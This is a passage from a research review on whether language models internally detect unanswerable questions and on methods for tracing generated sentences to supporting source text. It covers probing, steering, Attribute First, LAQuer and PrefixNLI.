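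The researchers concluded that better prompting, better decoding or a simple added classifier could fix the problem, but they left a systematic comparison to later work. They acknowledged that they had tested few models and datasets, and only questions about a given passage. They also described their results as a lower bound, because a model may encode answerability in ways that a linear method can't detect. That is true of the information in the hidden states, but the probe's score would be inflated if the probe relied on a shortcut.

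Whether this counts as the model "knowing" depends on the definition. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) use the word to mean only that a linear method can read the signal from the hidden state before the model answers. If the probe was detecting answerability itself, the 2023 models knew in that sense. However, they mostly did not decline to answer until the prompt allowed it.

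### Tests on newer models

Lavi and colleagues repeated the probing experiment on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used SQuAD 2.0, the newer RepLiQA dataset, and the versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that Slobodkin's team had built. A probe like the 2023 one detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions when trained and tested on the same dataset. On datasets it was not trained on, its recall dropped by 30.2% on average.

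Lavi and colleagues used a simpler method that transferred better overall. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, which gives a single direction, and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along it. Recall on unfamiliar datasets dropped by only 7.4%, although the ordinary probe still transferred better to MuSiQue. Much of the remaining loss came from the cut-off for classing a question as unanswerable, because scores ran higher on some datasets than on others. When the researchers reset the cut-off for each dataset, average F1 rose from 72.6 to 82.3. The 2023 probes had apparently learned a general signal mixed with features of their training data.

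Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) best address the worry that probes rely on shortcuts, in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They tested six open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and built their MuSiQue examples in pairs. Each question appeared once with the paragraphs it needed and once with one of those paragraphs replaced by a similar but useless one, so its wording could not reveal whether it was answerable. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored 0.77 to 0.90. A classifier given only which words occurred scored 0.48 on the MuSiQue pairs.

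That rules out simple vocabulary cues. It doesn't entirely rule out a probe that responds to how well the question and passage fit together, which a list of words doesn't capture. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems with missing information, but transfer between maths and passages ranged from good to worse than chance, depending on the model and layer. In conversations where a user supplied the details of a task one message at a time, probes trained on single questions classified the model as having enough information one or two turns too early in 74 to 98% of cases.

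Du and Hu included the kind of control that the erasure experiment lacked. They worked mainly with maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. In 11 models, one direction separated these from valid questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. Adding or subtracting that direction as the models generated text changed how often they treated a question as invalid. In the successful cases, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than for a random direction. On pairs of SQuAD questions, though, adding the direction to answerable ones increased abstention by only 4 to 24 points more than a random direction did. Du and Hu could not run the reverse test because the models almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions.

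Du and Hu argue that models detect the problem but don't connect it to refusing. The direction for impossible questions was almost perpendicular to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction. This fits what Slobodkin's team found, but the evidence comes from impossible maths and code questions, and refusing a harmful request is only one way of declining to answer.

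Lavi and colleagues also steered their models, using questions about passages. Steering strongly along their direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. They had chosen the direction because it made the word "unanswerable" more likely, so the result is good evidence that the direction controls abstaining, but weaker evidence that the models use it to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

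### Is a probe more useful than a prompt?

Kamiński and colleagues made four models abstain whenever a probe trained on other kinds of question flagged the input. Across questions about passages, maths problems and questions nobody can answer, the models behaved correctly 52 to 61% of the time, up from 32 to 43% without the probe. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary reached 58 to 66%. The probe's cut-off was again the weak point, since in two of the models it flagged nearly all the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions.

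Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a case where prompting alone failed but adding a probe helped. The questions came from Reddit without an accompanying passage, and some rested on a false assumption. When told to check for such assumptions, a model objected to sound questions as well as faulty ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe flagged a question tripled the share of objections that were justified. The probe's AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.73 across five models, but the models' confidence in their own answers did worse, at 0.50 to 0.58.

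Wagner's results also show how much the choice of test can inflate a probe's score. On SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with philosophical and unsolved ones, the same kind of probe scored 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.87, so most of that performance could be achieved without any information from the model.

### Guessing in current models

These studies needed access to hidden states, so they used open models, most of them small. For the leading commercial models, the closest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It tests recall of facts from training, without a supplied passage, so the behaviour it measures is related to what Slobodkin's team studied but not the same. The scoring rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to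 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on this test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model can raise its score by knowing more or by guessing less, so first place doesn't show how often Carbon guesses. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains on the firm's general index partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon scored 53 on that index, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.

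## How can a generated sentence be traced to the words that support it?

If a model answers a question from five long reports and puts "[3]" after a sentence, the reader knows which report to open but still has to search it. To be sure a claim isn't there, the reader has to read the whole report. ALCE, a method that Tianyu Gao and others published in 2023, produces this kind of citation by prompting a model to cite source documents by number as it writes. Researchers often use it as a baseline for new citation methods. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) found that ALCE cited an average of 2,153 tokens per sentence when it wrote long answers.

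### Choosing the evidence before writing

Slobodkin and Hirsch, that paper's equal first authors, proposed picking the evidence first and then writing the text from it. Their method builds on Controlled Text Reduction and has a model choose the highlights.

The method has three steps. In content selection, the model copies out spans of the documents word for word. For a summary it looks for important content, and for an answer it looks for content that bears on the question. A program then locates each span in the documents and discards any that it can't find. In sentence planning, the model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the output, and puts the groups in order. Finally it writes the sentences one at a time, aiming for the sentence $s_{i+1}$ that maximises

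$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i},\, C_{i+1})$$

This is the probability of the next sentence, given the sentences already written ($s_{1:i}$) and the group of spans assigned to the next one ($C_{i+1}$).

If the bridge story were spread over two articles, one group might contain "The council closed the Mill Street bridge" from one article and "cracks in two of its supports" from the other. The next group might contain only "Repairs will cost £3 million". After writing a sentence about the closure and the cracks, the model can continue with "Repairing it will cost £3 million", because it has access to the earlier sentence that mentions the bridge. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% connected better with the preceding text when the model had access to that text.

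The spans in each group then serve as the citation for the sentence the model wrote from them, so nobody has to search for evidence afterwards. The spans may not support everything in the sentence, though. The model receives them marked inside the documents, so it can pick up details from the surrounding text, and it can still invent details.

### Faster checks, but not always better support

The team measured support with Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). In the version used here, people read each output sentence with its citation and decide whether the citation fully supports it. The AIS score is the share of sentences that pass. AutoAIS is the same score computed with an entailment model instead of human readers.

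The human comparison with ALCE tested a variant of Attribute First that plans and writes in a single prompt, which had the best overall balance of automatic scores. The length figures are the average number of tokens cited per sentence:

| | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: time to check | 47 s | 22 s |
| Summaries: AIS | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: length of citation | 844 | 75 |
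| Long answers: time to check | 59 s | 35 s |
| Long answers: AIS | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Long answers: length of citation | 2,153 | 48 |

The time saved is 53% for summaries and 41% for long answers, an average of 47%. Slobodkin and Hirsch's team reports "over 50%" in their introduction, which is true only of summaries, and "almost 50%" in their conclusion, which is closer to the average.

For long answers, the shorter citations were quicker to check and better supported. For summaries, they were also quicker to check, but about one sentence in five went beyond its citation. Of the 109 sentences that failed the test across the study, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. A reader can look there, but the 22-second checking time doesn't include that search.

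On long answers, AutoAIS gave Attribute First a much larger lead over ALCE than the human judges did. It scored Attribute First at 89.3 and ALCE at 49.8, a gap of nearly 40 points, compared with 7 in the human evaluation. One likely reason is that the entailment model performs poorly on long documents. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, used GPT-4o to judge long answers because of the entailment model's input limit.

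The method also takes more computation, because each step needs its own call to the model and the full version makes a separate call for every sentence. Mistakes can carry over between steps, since later steps can drop an irrelevant span but aren't designed to recover an important one that content selection missed.

Wan and colleagues criticise plan-based methods such as Attribute First as rigid, because they often follow a fixed sequence of operations. In GenerationPrograms, the model first writes a short computer program for each output sentence. The program might use one module to fuse sentence 2 with sentence 101 and another to compress the result. Running the program produces the sentence, and the citation is the list of source sentences used as input.

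With sentence-level citations, this method raised attribution F1 on long answers from 54.0 to 82.8. Attribution F1 combines how fully the citations support the text with how many of them are relevant. But the answers' overlap with reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 39.9 to 32.3. The main comparison is with ALCE, so it doesn't show whether flexible programs work better than Attribute First's fixed steps.

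### Tracing a phrase that the reader picks

In the bridge example, the sentence "Repairing it will cost £3 million" cites a span that reads "Repairs will cost £3 million". The wording matches closely, but neither names the bridge, so the citation doesn't show that the repairs are to the Mill Street bridge.

*LAQuer*, short for "Localized Attribution Queries" (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), lets the reader mark any part of the output, from a single word to the whole text, and looks for the source spans that support it. The sentences in the paper's tests contained 2.6 facts on average, and a reader may doubt only one of them.

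In their example, a model has answered a question about labelling genetically modified food, and the reader marks "They deserve to know what they are eating". On its own, "they" could refer to anyone, so the system rewrites the sentence as "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating", a decontextualised fact, meaning a claim that makes sense alone. "Consumers" comes from the previous sentence, so the system also considers the sources cited for that sentence.

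It then searches the sources for support. One contains the line "They have a right to know what is in their food", where the pronoun is also unexplained. A complete attribution must include the earlier words on that page that identify "they" as consumers.

Hirsch and colleagues used this approach to test Attribute First's citations. On summaries, the AutoAIS score fell from 80.3 for facts as they appeared in the text to 58.0 after decontextualisation. On long answers, it fell from 88.0 to 83.9. The score did not drop like this for citations to whole documents, since the missing name is usually somewhere in the document.

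The team compared two ways of finding the source spans. One prompts a language model to copy them out. The other compares the hidden states of tokens in the output with those of tokens in the source and picks the closest matches. The second method had beaten GPT-4 prompting in earlier work, but only at finding the right paragraph. The table gives AutoAIS for decontextualised facts, with the average number of content words a reader would have to read in brackets:

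| Text searched | Method | Summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | No search | 84.5 (1,682) | 71.0 (4,637) |
| All documents | Prompting | 49.7 (32) | 65.4 (38) |
| All documents | Hidden states | 13.1 (28) | 18.0 (25) |
| Attribute First's citations | No search | 58.0 (33) | 83.9 (43) |
| Attribute First's citations | Prompting | 42.4 (15) | 69.6 (17) |
| Attribute First's citations | Hidden states | 13.2 (12) | 37.8 (14) |

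Prompting was far better than matching hidden states, but the original Attribute First citations did better than a prompted search of all the documents, for about the same amount of reading. On these scores, a reader who already has those citations gains little from a new search beyond a shorter passage, which is less likely to be sufficient.

A human check suggests that the automatic scores for long answers are too high. The researchers judged 20 examples for each combination of task and method, and found that Attribute First's citations supported 54% of decontextualised facts in both summaries and long answers. For long answers, that is 30 points below the AutoAIS score, though the estimate is rough because the sample was small.

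No readers took part in the main experiment. Instead, GPT-4o split the outputs into facts, and a program marked the matching words as if a reader had selected them. We therefore don't know how much time LAQuer would save. To estimate the possible benefit, the researchers used human-annotated summaries, where the source spans supporting one fact averaged 128 characters, 45% less than the 231 for those supporting a full sentence. They report a 54% reduction, apparently because they compared the 128 characters with the length of the complete source sentences behind one fact.

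### Can a citation be too short?

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues questioned the general preference for short citations. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four open models to answer questions and cite the blocks. They compared only statements for which the models had cited similar amounts of text, so that larger blocks wouldn't have an advantage just because they contained more.

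The best block size was usually four to eight sentences. Citing blocks of the best size improved citation F1 by a median of 40% over the finest citations, but block size had little effect on whether the answers were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single sentence often lacks the context a claim needs. In their example, one sentence names a person and another states the relationship in question, a problem similar to that of the "they" in LAQuer.

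Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, which favours large blocks because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. The researchers point out that recall, which doesn't have this bias, also fell when blocks became very large. That is good evidence against using very large blocks, but weaker evidence against using single sentences.

The result also doesn't apply directly to Attribute First, which chooses its spans before writing, because Wang and colleagues' models wrote and cited in one pass. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure how long people took to check the citations. They found that when a statement cited 8 to 15 separate sentences, only 30 to 39% of those sentences were relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine scattered sentences and discard most of them, so short citations don't necessarily mean less work.

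### Tracing sentences that are wrong

Most attribution methods look only for source text that supports a generated sentence. If they find none, the reader gets no link and can't tell whether the model invented the claim, garbled it or just failed to cite it. In *Where Did That Come From?* (2025), Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues proposed error-tolerant attribution, which also links incorrect sentences to the source.

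Suppose a summary says that the mayor introduced a climate initiative this week. A useful link might point to a source sentence in which the mayor denies any such plan, or to one saying that the prime minister announced it. If the source never mentions the initiative, the link can point to where a reader would expect to find it, such as the only passage about the mayor. Sometimes the source contains nothing relevant to link to.

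The researchers hired trained annotators to make these links for 300 summaries of interviews and meetings, whose transcripts averaged 950 words. In a sample of unfaithful sentences, almost half distorted something in the source, with 11% contradicting it and 36% nearly matching it, as in the prime minister example. Another 36% could be linked only to a place where the information should have been, and 17% had no useful link.

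Four NLP students then checked 76 summary sentences, with and without the human-made links. The links cut the average time by 30%, from 108 seconds to 76, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. When two annotators used links from Gemini 2.0, the best of the models tested, time fell from 118 seconds to 86, but accuracy dropped from 77% to 68%. They found Gemini's links less focused, often covering several paragraphs. This second test used only 14 documents, but it is closer to what a reader would get from an automatic system.

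The links can also help a model correct the kind of mistake it makes. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 15% of errors when given the unfaithful sentence and the full source, but 65% when given only the linked sentences in place of the full source. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with only the linked sentences, fixing 30% of errors compared with 45% with the full source. These percentages come from only 20 sentences.

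A larger user study shows that supporting evidence alone may not be enough. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people whether they would use sentences from generated answers as written. The sources both supported and contradicted some of these sentences. People correctly rejected 27.9% of those sentences when they had only the documents, 23.4% when they could also see highlighted supporting sentences, and 51.9% when the highlights included contradicting sentences too.

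The small drop with supporting highlights could be due to chance, but those highlights clearly didn't produce the improvement that highlighting contradictions did. This matters for Attribute First because its citations are the spans the model used to write the sentence. If another document disagrees, the method doesn't require the citation to include it. Human annotators made the highlights in this study, so the results show the value of accurate links to contradictions, and an automatic system might help less.

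### Catching an error in mid-sentence

In *PrefixNLI* (2025), on which Slobodkin is third author, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues tried to stop unsupported text before the model finishes writing it. Ordinary entailment models evaluate complete sentences, but a language model chooses one token at a time, so the team had to define entailment for unfinished text. They count a fragment as entailed if it has a sensible completion that is faithful to the source. If the source is about a goalkeeper named Nicky, "Former goalkeeper" counts as entailed, but "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" does not.

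MiniTruePrefixes, a checker with one billion parameters, was trained on fragments of summaries with known errors. Every fragment that ended before the summary's first unsupported phrase was a positive example, and every fragment that included the whole phrase was a negative one.

On two test sets, its F1 for detecting unfaithful fragments was 78.1 and 47.6, compared with 72.9 and 33.3 for MiniCheck, an existing checker of similar size. It was much weaker near the start of a sentence, with an F1 of 27.0 when given less than about a third of the sentence, though the same model without the extra training on fragments scored 4.9.

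During writing, the checker estimates the probability $p_i$ that the source entails the text so far plus each likely next token. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the system lowers that token's score $\ell_i$:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \lambda \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the checker gives "Jeremy" a probability of 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1, the probability of "Jeremy" relative to any unpenalized token falls to a quarter of what it was. The model can still choose "Jeremy" if its original probability was high enough.

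Checking the fragment itself is much faster than drafting ahead, which is what Slobodkin's 2023 model for Controlled Text Reduction did. With a small Llama model, the new method took 4.8 seconds to produce a summary, while a similar look-ahead method took 114 seconds. Checking the fragment also avoids penalising a good token for an error later in the draft.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and used another entailment model to measure the share of summary sentences that the source supported. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the checker raised this share from 76.2% to 82.4% on XSum and from 80.1% to 85.8% on CNN/Daily Mail. An eight-billion-parameter Llama without the checker scored 81.5% and 87.9%, so the smaller model with the checker scored slightly higher on XSum but lower on CNN/Daily Mail. The checker nearly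 tripled the writing time of the smallest model but added only about 40% for the largest.

An entailment model both guided the writing and produced the main score, which could inflate the gains, but ratings from GPT-4.1 also improved at every model size. The method needs access to the model's token scores, so it can't be used with commercial models that don't expose them. It also doesn't produce citations, so a reader would still need an attribution method to check the result.
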